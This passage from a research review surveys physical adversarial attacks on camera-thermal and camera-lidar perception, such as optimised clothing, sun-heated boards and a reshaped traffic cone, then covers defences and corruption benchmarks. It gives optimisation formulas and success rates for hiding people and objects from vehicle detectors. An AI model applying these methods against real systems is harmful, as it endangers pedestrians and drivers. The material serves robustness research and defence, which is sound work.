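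These rates come from 120 pairs of stored images in which YOLOv3 normally found the person, and an attack counted as a success only if YOLOv3 missed the person in both images. Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size in the same places succeeded 5.2% of the time. The patches' outline therefore accounts for most of the effect in stored images, unlike in several of the thermal-only studies. Moving the patches by five pixels also lowered the success rate, to 55%.

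In the physical trials, Wei and colleagues filmed a person wearing the patches for 20 seconds in each condition. The success rate was 73.5% from the front at 4 metres, 71% at 6 metres and 57% outdoors. It dropped to 46.5% with the camera 30° to the side. Each rate comes from about 200 very similar frames, and they report no rate for the same person without patches. They set the confidence threshold at 0.7, so a detection at 0.65 counted as a miss.

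Zhu and colleagues later included the patch in a broader trial, where it did much worse. The colour detector missed people holding the patch 21% of the time, compared with 9.4% for people in ordinary clothes. For the thermal detector, the rates were 22.2% and 11.6%. The patch was at a disadvantage because the trial used newer detectors and included views from the side and behind.

An attacker can also use sunlight to turn a printed pattern into a thermal one. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, start from the temperature at which a sunlit surface radiates as much heat as it absorbs:

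T = (αG/(εσ) + T_a⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the power of the sunlight per square metre, ε is the emissivity, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T_a is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. The paper gives α as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. In sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, with an emissivity of 0.9 and surroundings at 20°C, the formula gives about 110°C for black and 47°C for white. A real board would stay much cooler because the formula leaves out the heat that air carries away. For the design, the researchers photographed printed colour charts with both cameras and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour looks in a thermal image, rather than relying on the formula.

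Long and colleagues put the printed boards on vehicle roofs and filmed them from drones. The optimised board had a success rate of 71.5% against colour detection and 75.6% against thermal detection, while plain-coloured boards reached at most 5.5% and 10.9%. They report that the boards worked at distances from about 10 to 90 metres, much farther than any worn pattern, but they don't give a success rate for each distance. The boards were 1.2 metres wide, which partly explains the range. The researchers point out that the attack works in cloudy weather, but it needs sunlight, so the effect should fade after dark, when a thermal camera is most useful.

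### Clothing with separate colour and thermal areas

Flat patches mostly fail from the side, so Zhu and colleagues designed a shirt and trousers to deceive a detector from every direction. Their 3D models of a person and clothing contained only colours, so they photographed real clothes with a thermal camera and fitted the photographs to a flat map of the clothing's surface. Each point on the garment then had both a colour and a heat value, which let a program produce matching colour and thermal images of a pose from any angle. The program pasted these onto pairs of street images and adjusted the clothing's pattern to lower the detector's confidence.

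The garment is a grid of small cells, each either printed fabric or metal film. The fabric can have any colour and lets body heat show, while the film has a fixed colour and looks cold. The values of a cell are

x = p(r, g, b, t_body) + (1 − p)(r_film, g_film, b_film, t_film)

where r, g and b are the red, green and blue values, t is the heat value, and p is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The areas don't overlap because film over a print would hide or dim it. An earlier design called MIC used transparent film, but this still blocked 30% of the light.

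The cells are difficult to optimise because the usual methods change values in small steps, while p must be either 0 or 1. If p settles at 0.5, the program optimises the colours for a half-film that nobody can make, and rounding p at the end spoils the pattern. Zhu and colleagues therefore round p in a random 70% of the cells at each step and adjust only the colours there. In the other 30%, they hold the colours fixed and adjust p. This random rounding raised the success rate in digital tests from between 46% and 88%, depending on the detector, to at least 98.8%.

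The table shows the share of people that each detector missed. The digital tests used 500 background image pairs and showed the person from 20 directions, at eight distances between 2.5 and 20 metres. The physical trials used 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos of five volunteers. The cameras filmed them from all sides, indoors and outdoors, at 2 to 15 metres.

| Type of fusion | Optimised clothing, digital | Optimised clothing, physical | Random pattern, physical | Ordinary clothes, physical |
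|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100.0% | 73.5% | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| Middle | 100.0% | 76.5% | 21.5% | 19.6% |
| Late | 99.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| None, colour detector | 98.8% | 61.2% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| None, thermal detector | 99.4% | 64.4% | 9.7% | 11.6% |

Random patterns of the same materials hid people no better than ordinary clothes, so the arrangement of the materials matters. The three fusion models are fairly comparable because they come from the same research project, and none of the three fusion stages offered much protection.

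The last two rows count misses in each channel separately, so they don't show how often both detectors missed the same person at the same time. From those figures, that share could be between 25.6% and 61.2%. The true value matters for a vehicle that brakes when either detector reports a person.

A garment designed for one detector may fail against another. In digital tests, the pattern for the early-fusion model worked 99% of the time on the middle-fusion model, but only 11.2% on the late-fusion model and 1% on the pair of independent detectors. Zhu and colleagues therefore also optimised one pattern against all four systems together, by minimising

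L = w₁L_early + w₂L_middle + w₃L_late + w₄L_independent

where each L is a system's confidence that it has found the person and each w is a weight. The combined pattern succeeded at least 96% of the time on those four systems and between 76% and 99% on four others that the researchers had not used in the design. A wearer would therefore not need to know exactly which detector is in use, at least if the digital results carry over to real clothes.

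### Moving a target in one image only

In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) attack the alignment between the colour and thermal images. Their method, CamoShift, puts a camouflaged patch on a vehicle and also shifts the vehicle in the thermal image, so that a fusion model combines the vehicle's colour features with thermal features of the background. The maximum shift is 12 to 48 pixels, depending on the vehicle's size. On the fusion model COMO, adding the shift raised the attack's success rate from 44.2% to 60.2%, and better tuning raised it to 64.2%.

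The researchers made the shift by editing stored images, and a patch on a real vehicle would not cause it. They say it represents the mismatch between two cameras that record a moving scene at slightly different times. The result is good evidence that fusion models are sensitive to misalignment, but weak evidence of a practical attack. A large shift would also create the kind of conflict that an agreement check is meant to detect.

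### One shape for camera and lidar

A solid object can mislead a camera and a lidar together because its shape determines both where the laser points land and how its outline and shading appear in the image. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this to make a traffic cone that neither sensor's detector reported.

A program started with a 3D model of an ordinary cone and could move each point on its surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. At every step, it calculated the camera image and lidar points that the new shape would produce, ran both detectors, and changed the shape to lower the sum of their confidence scores. If both detectors miss the object, no rule for combining their results can recover it.

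The main difficulty was in the lidar software, which divides space into cells and counts the points in each. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small change in shape usually leaves the count unchanged, and the program can't tell which change would help. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth one. For a cell of length L centred at u_c, they calculate

d = (L/2)[1 + tanh(μ(|u − u_c| − L/2))]

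where u is the point's position along one axis and μ sets how sharp the boundary is. The factor 1 − d/L is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside. Multiplying the factors for the three axes shows how far the point counts as inside. A simpler method, which uses |u − u_c| itself as d, would give a value of only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 to a point that is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of a cell of length 1, although the point is fully inside. The tanh version gives almost exactly 1.

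The researchers digitally placed the cone, a bench and a child's toy car in 100 KITTI driving scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, and tested four combinations of lidar and camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware. Both detectors missed the cone and the bench every time, and the toy car at least 91% of the time. When the cone had random dents of similar size instead, both missed it only 8% of the time. The attack with the original cone succeeded more than 95% of the time at various distances between 5 and 35 metres.

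The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, a vehicle's lidar detector missed a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in 107 of 108 scans, but it also missed an ordinary box of that size in 15 of 99. The researchers lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera. They tested both sensors only in a laboratory, on a specially shaped cone at less than one-sixth of full size. Both detectors missed this cone at 18 of 20 positions but found an ordinary cone at 19. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors.

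In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo at 30 kilometres per hour hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. The runs differed only slightly, so they amount to one scenario repeated many times. Hitting a light plastic cone would do little damage, so the danger depends on what the object is made of or what it marks.

None of the objects was more than 1.6 metres on its longest side, and the researchers avoided anything the size of a car because it would be hard to make. They also tested only late fusion with fixed rules, so the results don't show how well the attack works on models that learn to combine the two channels.

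An object that deceives both a colour camera and a depth camera would have to suit the type of depth camera. A stereo camera calculates distance from the same surface pattern that a colour detector uses, so one print might mislead both. A time-of-flight camera, like a lidar, responds mainly to shape, so the attacker would probably need a solid object. These predictions are based on how the sensors work, and the lidar results don't establish that either attack would succeed.

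### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Knowledge used in the design | Object | Distance tested | Direction tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified patch | Confidence scores from both detectors | Shaped insulation | 4 and 6 m | Within 30° of the front |
| Sun-heated board | Internals of similar detectors | Large printed board | About 10–90 m | From a drone, all round |
| Colour-thermal clothing | Internals of the target or similar models | Shirt and trousers | 2–15 m | All round |
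| Shaped cone | Internals of both detectors, sensor data from the road | 3D-printed object | 3–3.5 m at full scale; 5–35 m digitally | Ahead of the car |

Attacking two sensors instead of one mainly adds preparation. The attacker has to predict how one object will look to both sensors, which takes matched images, a 3D model or measurements of materials. A coat designed to fool only a thermal camera needs a model of its heat but can be any colour, and a heat lamp needs even less preparation.

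Except for AdvB's bulbs, these objects need no power, aiming or timing once finished, so they are easier to use than a laser that has to follow a moving lidar. The clothing worked over a similar range to thermal-only clothing, so fooling a second sensor did not obviously shorten the distance. But the trials only went up to 15 metres, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 16 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

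### Defences

The studies mostly tested general defences, such as filtering the input or retraining the detector on attacked images. The table gives attack success rates from the four studies that report such tests.

| Attack | Defence | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified patch | Smoothing the images | 73.3% | 64.2% |
| Unified patch | Adversarial training | 73.3% | 50.0% |
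| Shaped cone | Median smoothing of both inputs | 100% | 66% |
| Shaped bench | Retraining the camera detector | 100% | 69% |
| CamoShift | Adversarial training | 78.4% | 52.1% |
| CamoShift | Cleaning the input images | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Colour-thermal clothing | Eight methods, tested separately | At least 98.8% | At least 70% |

About half of the attacks still succeeded against the best defence. Smoothing probably does little to the unified patch because its uniform surface has no fine detail to remove. For the cone, median smoothing did not reduce normal detection, but Cao and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks can bypass this and the other input filters they tested. The team could retrain only the camera detector because Apollo doesn't publish the training data for its own models.

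A third sensor might help if it measures something the attacker has not controlled. The colour-thermal clothing leaves the wearer's shape unchanged, so a lidar or depth camera should still measure a person-sized object, although metal film may reflect some of the light away. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at different positions, but they tested neither, and they warn that an object's shape can affect radar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that a 2024 study by Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

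## Benchmarks for sensor faults and bad weather

Filtering and retraining, which attack studies often test as defences, are also common remedies for fog, noise and broken sensors. Researchers compare these remedies using corruption benchmarks, which damage test data in fixed ways and measure how much accuracy a model loses. The best-known benchmarks leave out depth and thermal cameras, and newer ones that include them often use generic noise.

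### How a corruption benchmark is built

The designers start with a clean test set, such as 1,000 street images in which someone has marked every pedestrian. They choose a list of corruptions, write a program that imitates each one, and apply it at several severity levels. The correct answers stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the damage. A common score is

R = average over all c and s of A(c, s)/A_clean

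where A(c, s) is the model's accuracy under corruption c at severity s, and A_clean is its accuracy on the clean images. If a detector scores 0.80 on clean images and 0.72, 0.60 and 0.36 in three levels of fog, the ratios are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.45, and R is 0.70. A relative score can flatter a weak model. A detector that drops from 0.50 to 0.40 has an R of 0.80, but it still performs worse in fog than the first detector does on average.

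Most of these tests are modelled on ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, weather and compression, to colour photographs at five severity levels and measures how often a program misidentifies the object. The corruptions imitate problems that affect ordinary cameras.

Severity levels are only a rough guide to difficulty. *SenseWeather* (2026), a benchmark for robots in extreme conditions, found that stronger simulated weather reliably made images look worse but did not reliably make the robot's task harder.

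### Missing, partly missing and noisy channels

In *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested five models that label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, pedestrian or car. They used DELIVER, a simulated driving dataset introduced in *Delivering Arbitrary-Modal Semantic Segmentation* (2023). Its four channels are colour, depth, lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel.

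The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that have that label in both the model's output and the ground truth by the number that have it in either, then averages the results over the 25 classes.

To simulate a missing sensor, Liao and colleagues set its whole channel to zero. They tested all 15 combinations with at least one working sensor and summarised the results in two ways. One is a plain average, which *Centering the Value of Every Modality* (2024) had already used on DELIVER. The other assumes that each sensor fails independently with probability p:

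E(p) = Σ pᵏ(1 − p)⁴⁻ᵏ × mIoU

The sum covers the 15 combinations, k is the number of failed sensors, and the researchers rescale the weights to add up to 1. For CMNeXt, the plain average is 37.9% but E(0.1) is 60.4%, because E(0.1) gives the fully working system about 66% of the weight, while the plain average gives it one-fifteenth. Neither figure measures performance against an attacker, who would not pick sensors at random.

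To simulate a partly missing channel, the researchers set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of its data to zero. For the noise test, they added noise to all four channels at once. The event data received only scattered extreme values, while the other three channels also received small random changes to every value.

| Model | All four channels intact | No colour | No depth | A quarter of depth missing | Mild noise in all channels |
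|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3% | 51.0% | 22.9% | 47.8% | 35.2% |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9% | 54.9% | 16.2% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| MAGIC | 66.1% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 44.0% | 24.0% |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3% | 58.3% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 33.1% |
| StitchFusion | 68.2% | 55.7% | 33.7% | 47.5% | 24.9% |

Every model tested by Liao and colleagues lost more performance without depth than without colour. They emphasise that CMNeXt relies too much on colour, but its score fell by 15 points without colour and by 43 without depth. MAGIC and MAGIC++, which select the most useful channel for each image, lost the least without depth.

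DELIVER may make depth seem more useful than it is. Its images come from CARLA, a driving simulator whose sensors Jungerman and colleagues describe as idealised, so models trained on it probably learned to rely on nearly perfect distances. DELIVER includes cloud, fog, rain, night and five sensor faults (motion blur, overexposure, underexposure, lidar jitter and low resolution in the event camera), but none of the faults is specific to the depth camera.

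*Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) reports a different pattern on DSEC, a collection of real driving recordings. All the models tested did much worse with only depth or only event data, which suggests that they relied mainly on colour.

When a model trained on several channels loses some of them, it can also do worse than a simpler model trained only on those that remain. When CMNeXt lost everything except colour, it scored 22.5%. A smaller version trained only on colour scored 51.3% on DELIVER, according to *MemorySAM* (2025). The DSEC study also found that models trained for a particular combination of sensors did noticeably better than models left with that combination after losing other sensors. A robot with enough computing power could therefore keep a separate colour-only model as a backup.

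MAGIC lost nearly as much accuracy with a quarter of the depth data missing as with all of it missing. Losing part of the data can evidently do almost as much damage as complete sensor failure, at least if the model can't detect which values are missing.

With the strongest noise, no model scored above 9.3%. All four channels had noise, so the test can't show which one caused the low scores. It therefore provides little evidence about an attack that falsifies only the depth image.

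### Driving benchmarks with lidar

Many driving benchmarks corrupt data from nuScenes, whose vehicles carried six colour cameras, a lidar and five radars. The vehicles had no depth or thermal cameras, so these benchmarks can't test either type.

MultiCorrupt is a benchmark for models that combine cameras with lidar. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses five of its corruption types at three severity levels: fewer lidar beams, misalignment in space, misalignment in time, fog, and motion blur. The misalignment tests are especially relevant to fusion because the combined data can be wrong even when each sensor's data is sound.

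Robo3D concentrates on lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) takes six corruptions from it: fog, snow, motion blur, missing beams, incomplete echoes, and crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up stray pulses. The paper adds six camera corruptions from a related benchmark, RoboBEV, and three that affect both sensors at the same severity. Several projects have used the name nuScenes-C for their own corrupted versions of the nuScenes dataset, some of which corrupt only the camera data or only the lidar data.

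An earlier benchmark had already corrupted both the lidar and the cameras, although the 2026 study claims that existing methods corrupt only one or the other. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) tests programs that draw road maps from sensor data. Of its 13 corruption types, two affect only the cameras, two affect only the lidar, and nine affect both. Joint corruptions matter because snow, for example, obscures the camera's view and scatters the lidar's light at the same time.

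RoboDepth corrupts colour images and measures how well a model can still estimate depth from them. It does not test depth cameras, so a good score is no evidence that a robot can cope with a faulty depth sensor.

### Depth cameras on robots

*Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Robust-Ego3D, a benchmark for programs that use colour and depth video to track a moving camera and build a 3D model of its surroundings. It has 1,000 simulated videos and 124 settings, which cover faults in colour images, depth images, motion and timing.

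The researchers chose the depth faults after comparing simulated and real recordings. In one widely used real dataset, 25% of the depth values were missing, compared with 0.39% in a simulated one. They therefore removed values at random, eroded the edges of objects and limited the camera's range. They also added random noise.

Noisy depth did much more harm than missing depth, which had little effect. Noise raised the tracking error of one program, GO-SLAM, from 0.46 to 3.78 centimetres, and the program did worse than its colour-only version.

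The difference comes from how these programs find the camera's position T. In simplified form, they solve

minimise over T: Σ |Dᵢ − D̂ᵢ(T)|, over valid pixels i

where Dᵢ is the measured depth and D̂ᵢ(T) is the depth that the 3D model predicts from that position. A missing value drops out of the sum, while a wrong value pulls the estimate towards a wrong position. This probably also explains why missing depth did so much more harm in the segmentation benchmark. Those models received zeros as if they were measurements, with nothing to mark them as missing. A false depth image from an attack is closer to the noise case because its values look valid.

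Depth noise also harmed *F2G-Pose* (2026) more than changes in exposure, colour balance and lighting did. *F2G-Pose* estimates the position and orientation of objects, which depends on exact distances.

Two studies of robots that handle objects use more realistic faults. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) simulates missing measurements, errors at the edges of objects, and plausible distances that belong to the wrong surface. It bases the severity of these faults on the behaviour of real depth cameras, and also tests real robots with transparent and shiny objects. However, the study trains its own method on noisy depth and compares it with published methods trained on clean depth, so the comparison doesn't show how much of any advantage comes from the method's design.

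*PrismWAM* (2026) tests a robot with depth noise that grows with distance and with missing depth values around edges. The two higher noise levels also add connected holes that last a few frames. At the mildest level, the robot succeeded in 71.25% of trials, compared with 70.75% with clean depth. Because the researchers retrained the model at each level, this result shows that it can learn to work with a known kind of noise, but not how it would handle an unfamiliar fault.

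### Colour and thermal images together

*Shifting Focus by Reliability* (Shi, Li and He, 2026) has the most detailed colour-thermal test in this group. It simulates ten colour faults and nine thermal faults. The thermal faults include several that occur in real detectors, such as stripes, dead pixels, fixed patterns, ghost images and marks left by the sun. In the main test, each image pair receives a random fault of random severity in both channels.

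The mAP of the detector ICAFusion fell from 82.8% to 40.5% on FLIR driving images and from 76.6% to 34.7% on KAIST, another collection of colour and thermal street images. Accuracy on clean images predicted robustness poorly. YOLOv11-RGBT had the best clean score of the ordinary detectors on FLIR, 84.4%, but fell to 42.5%. ProbEn, a late-fusion method, fell from 79.6% to 45.4%, the highest degraded score among them. Late fusion may help because a fault in one image can't spread through the features of the other.

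Shi and colleagues also tested remedies on the FLIR images. They added a small network that estimates the type and severity of each fault and adjusts the fusion layers accordingly. The better of two versions raised ICAFusion's score under corruption from 40.5% to 61.3%. Fixed adjustments trained on the same faults reached 57.7%, so most of the improvement came from training on corrupted images. Changing only the weight of each channel raised the score to at most 47.9%.

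The adjustments barely helped when the images were misaligned. ICAFusion's score fell from 82.8% with perfect alignment to 61.4% with a shift of 4 pixels, 28.5% with 8 pixels and 9.6% with 16. The added network raised the score at 8 pixels only to 29.9%.

A shift of this size could easily occur on a real vehicle. If two cameras are 5 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 765 pixels, an object 5 metres away shifts between their images by 765 × 0.05/5, or about 8 pixels, relative to a distant background. Software that aligns the images only for distant objects would misplace a pedestrian at 5 metres by the same 8 pixels.

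Other colour-thermal studies test fewer faults. *TriNetra* (2026), a surveillance system, calculates a reliability score for each thermal image from its contrast, sharpness, saturation and agreement with the colour image, and uses the score to decide how much thermal data to admit. These are its results on corrupted thermal images:

| Rule for using the thermal image | mAP |
|---|---|
| According to its reliability | 43.6% |
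| A fixed share | 38.4% |
| In full | 29.2% |
| Not at all | 25.0% |

Using the damaged thermal image in full was still better than using none, so switching off a suspect sensor may harm perception more than the fault does. A reliability score based on contrast and sharpness would probably detect some of the dimming that a heat lamp causes, but it might miss a bright, sharp ghost image in the shape of a person.

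*RA-SOD* (2026), a paper on finding the most conspicuous object in a scene, adds hot blocks to thermal images or compresses their contrast. *RTFDNet* (2026) tests how well models label every pixel when the colour or thermal image is lost, corrupted or unstable.

### Which sensors the benchmarks cover

In this table, "clean" means that models receive the sensor's data without the benchmark corrupting it. The last column lists faults that are specific to depth, lidar or thermal sensors.

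| Benchmark | Year | Colour | Depth camera | Lidar | Thermal | Missing sensor | Sensor-specific faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| RoboDepth | 2023 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
| DELIVER | 2023 | Yes | Clean | Yes | No | No | Lidar jitter |
| Robo3D | 2023 | No | No | Yes | No | Some beams | Crosstalk, incomplete echoes |
| nuScenes-C | 2023 | Some versions | No | Some versions | No | Varies | Varies |
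| MultiCorrupt | 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Cameras | Fewer lidar beams |
| Map construction | 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Lost camera frames | Two lidar-only types |
| Liao and colleagues | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Robust-Ego3D | 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part of the depth image | Eroded edges, limited range |
| Shi and colleagues | 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Fixed patterns, dead pixels, ghosts, sun marks |
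| *RA-SOD* | 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Hot blocks |
| *PrismWAM* | 2026 | Clean | Yes | No | No | Part of the depth image | Missing edges, connected holes |

None of these benchmarks corrupts both depth-camera and thermal images, so anyone building a robot with both sensors would have to combine results from different tasks and models. The thermal tests are the newest, so other researchers have had little time to repeat them.

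### Generic noise and real sensor faults

Some simulated faults have a sound physical basis. *F2G-Pose* uses depth noise with a standard deviation of

σ(z) = α + βz²

where z is the distance, and α and β set the strength. The squared term suits a stereo camera, in which a small disparity error δd changes the distance by about z²δd/(fB).

The same formula models false matches poorly. If the study's values are in metres, σ at its strongest setting is about 6 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres. A repeating pattern that makes a surface 3 metres away appear 21 metres away causes an error of 18 metres, or more than 300 standard deviations, which random noise would practically never produce.

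Wrapped distances in a time-of-flight camera also differ from random noise, because a whole wall can appear several metres too close while its surface remains smooth. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the random noise but leaves the wall in the wrong place. None of the depth benchmarks above lists this fault.

Simulated holes in depth data are more realistic. Both Robust-Ego3D and *PrismWAM* remove values around edges, where stereo cameras often lose depth. But Robust-Ego3D scatters its other missing values at random, while a real hole usually covers a connected area, such as a window. *PrismWAM* simulates connected holes, but each covers only about 1.5% of the valid pixels.

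Generic corruptions of thermal images often separate effects that occur together in a real camera. *RA-SOD* tests a hot block and low contrast as separate faults, but a hot object can cause low contrast through equalization. Pasting a hot block into a finished 8-bit image misses this effect because it leaves the pedestrians as bright as before.

Single images also can't show how a calibration shadow appears and disappears over time. The sun marks in the test by Shi and colleagues may look similar, but the researchers add them to each image independently. They describe the simulated faults as motivated by sensor physics, not as calibrated copies of a particular camera's faults, and leave tests on naturally occurring sensor failures to future work.

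### Simulating the measurement

VisionSIM, a simulator by Jungerman and colleagues, produces faults at an earlier stage. It first renders a clean scene with exact distances and temperatures, then calculates what each sensor would measure. Researchers can run the same scene through several sensor models to compare sensors under identical conditions.

A simplified time-of-flight camera shows what this adds. Suppose it takes three readings in succession,

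Bᵢ = β[1 + cos(φ − 120° × i)], for i = 0, 1, 2

where φ is the phase of the returning light and β is its strength. At 20 megahertz, a hand 1.25 metres away has a phase of 60°, and a wall 2.5 metres away has a phase of 120°. Let β be 1 for the hand and 0.2 for the wall. If the hand moves out of a pixel's view after the first reading, the three readings are 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Together they give a phase of about 12°, or a distance of 0.24 metres. The pixel reports something much closer than either the hand or the wall. Blurring a finished depth image could never produce this error because it only gives distances between the two.

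VisionSIM simulates this kind of motion error, as well as wrapping, saturation and strong background light. Its thermal model calculates how objects warm and cool, then adds the delay of the detector:

yₙ = a·yₙ₋₁ + (1 − a)·xₙ, with a = e^(−Δt/τ)

Here xₙ is the ideal value in frame n, yₙ is the recorded value, Δt is the time between frames, and τ is the detector's response time. At 60 frames per second with a τ of 10 milliseconds, a is about 0.19. A pixel that suddenly faces a hot object records 81% of the change in the first frame and 96% by the second frame. The smear therefore trails behind a moving object, whereas ordinary blur spreads to both sides.

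Jungerman and colleagues compared the simulator with real sensors. For a mug filling with hot tea, the simulated warming differed from a FLIR Boson's recording by 7.6% of the temperature range on average. For a time-of-flight camera facing a stop sign, the average phase error was 0.13 radians. They convert this to 5.3 centimetres at 40 megahertz, but the standard phase-to-distance formula gives 7.8 centimetres. They also fitted a lidar model to a real device, which reduced its depth error by about 1.5 metres.

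These are good results for individual scenes, but they don't show how accurate VisionSIM is in general. The released dataset contains 100 indoor scenes, and the simulated sensors are not yet connected to a robot's controls. VisionSIM also can't directly simulate light scattering through fog, so it doesn't replace the weather benchmarks.

The thermal model leaves out effects that matter for attacks, including fixed-pattern noise and the drift that accumulates between corrections. Its output also rises linearly with the detector's temperature. A researcher would first have to add the camera's non-uniformity correction and equalization to reproduce a calibration shadow or a pedestrian dimmed by a heat lamp.

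## Tests against deliberate attack

A corruption benchmark measures how well a model performs on inputs that have been degraded, but not by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that their benchmark, ImageNet-C, tests common corruptions and not worst-case attacks. The same network can do well on one type of test and fail the other completely.

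*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of image-recognition networks, covering both corrupted images and deliberate attacks. Its reference network, which had ordinary training, recognises 94.78% of clean images and an average of 73.46% of images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage. It recognises none when attacked by someone who can change each pixel value by at most about 3% of the full range.

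### Why noise is a poor substitute for an attacker

The two tests measure different quantities:

average accuracy = probability that F(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn at random

robust accuracy = share of images x for which F(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ

Here F is the network, x an image, y its correct label, δ a change to the image and Δ the set of changes the test allows. If a network classifies an image correctly under 999 of the 1,000 allowed changes, its average accuracy on that image is 99.9% but its robust accuracy is zero.

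A simple model shows why random noise is unlikely to produce the harmful change. Suppose a network multiplies each of n pixel values by +w or −w and adds the results. If noise randomly raises or lowers every pixel by ε, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about √n × εw. An attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so the effects add up to a shift of nεw. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, have 3,072 values each, so the attacker shifts the total about 55 times as far as the noise does. For a thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels, the factor would be about 570.

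Real networks are more complex. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, lists such near-linear behaviour as one of three proposed explanations for adversarial examples and reports that researchers have not agreed on a cause.

Resistance to attacks does not guarantee resistance to bad weather, so a robot builder needs to test for both. In an example by Croce and colleagues, three networks trained against attacks recognised only 22.0% to 38.8% of images in the thickest simulated fog, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network. They add that such training helps on average across all types of corruption.

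### How RobustBench and AutoAttack work

RobustBench limits the attacker in one of two ways. The more common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the limit is 4/255. The other limit applies to the whole image and requires that, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the square root of the summed squared changes not exceed 0.5. An attacker who spreads the changes evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can change each value by about 2.3/255, but may instead make larger changes to a few pixels.

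The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two repeatedly change the image in the direction that increases the network's error fastest, and each uses a different measure of error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. The fourth, a black-box attack, uses only the network's outputs. The attacks need no manual tuning, so researchers can't make their own model look more robust by choosing weak settings.

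Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. In a demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues show that a network kept 58% accuracy against a simple attack but only 52% against two of AutoAttack's four attacks. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each network by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

To make the test reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude networks that choose at random, that solve an optimisation problem for each image, or that generally have zero gradients. When the gradient is zero, a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output, so the attack has no direction to follow. The last restriction would be a problem for depth and thermal systems. The output changes in jumps when stereo software selects the single best disparity or a camera rounds 14-bit values to 8 bits. Cao and colleagues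 had to replace such a step in lidar software with a smooth curve before they could optimise their traffic cone.

RobustBench ranks image classifiers on colour photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In 2022 the project added corruptions that use the shape of the scene to place fog and blur realistically, but the networks still receive only a colour image. The ranking includes no depth images, thermal images, object detectors or models that combine sensors. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 adversarially trained networks on the main CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024. The best correctly classifies 73.71% of images under attack.

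Some researchers doubt that AutoAttack is a realistic test even for colour images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple programs detect nearly all AutoAttack images at the 8/255 limit, so the attack would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack as a model of real attacks. However, an attacker who knew about the detection program would try to evade it, which AutoAttack doesn't do.

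### What 8/255 means in metres and degrees

The 8/255 limit on pixel changes keeps the object in a colour photograph recognisable, so the correct answer stays the same. With a depth image, the correct answer can change because the pixel values are the distances that a robot uses.

Suppose software stores distances from 0 to 10 metres as values from 0 to 255, evenly spaced. A change of 8 steps is then

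10 m × 8/255 = 0.31 m

A change of 8/255 in a stored depth value equals 0.16 metres if the software stores distances up to 5 metres, and 2.5 metres if it stores distances up to 80 metres. An error of 0.16 metres would make a robot arm miss a cup, while a car might tolerate an error of 2.5 metres at long range. A benchmark that applied 8/255 to systems with different ranges would therefore give each a different test.

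The conversion from perturbation size to distance can also vary within one image. If the software stores disparities from 0 to 64 pixels instead of distances, a perturbation of 8/255 is a change of 2 pixels. With the small stereo camera from the earlier example (fB = 84), an object at 3 metres can then appear 2.8 to 3.2 metres away, and one at 21 metres can appear 14 to 42 metres away.

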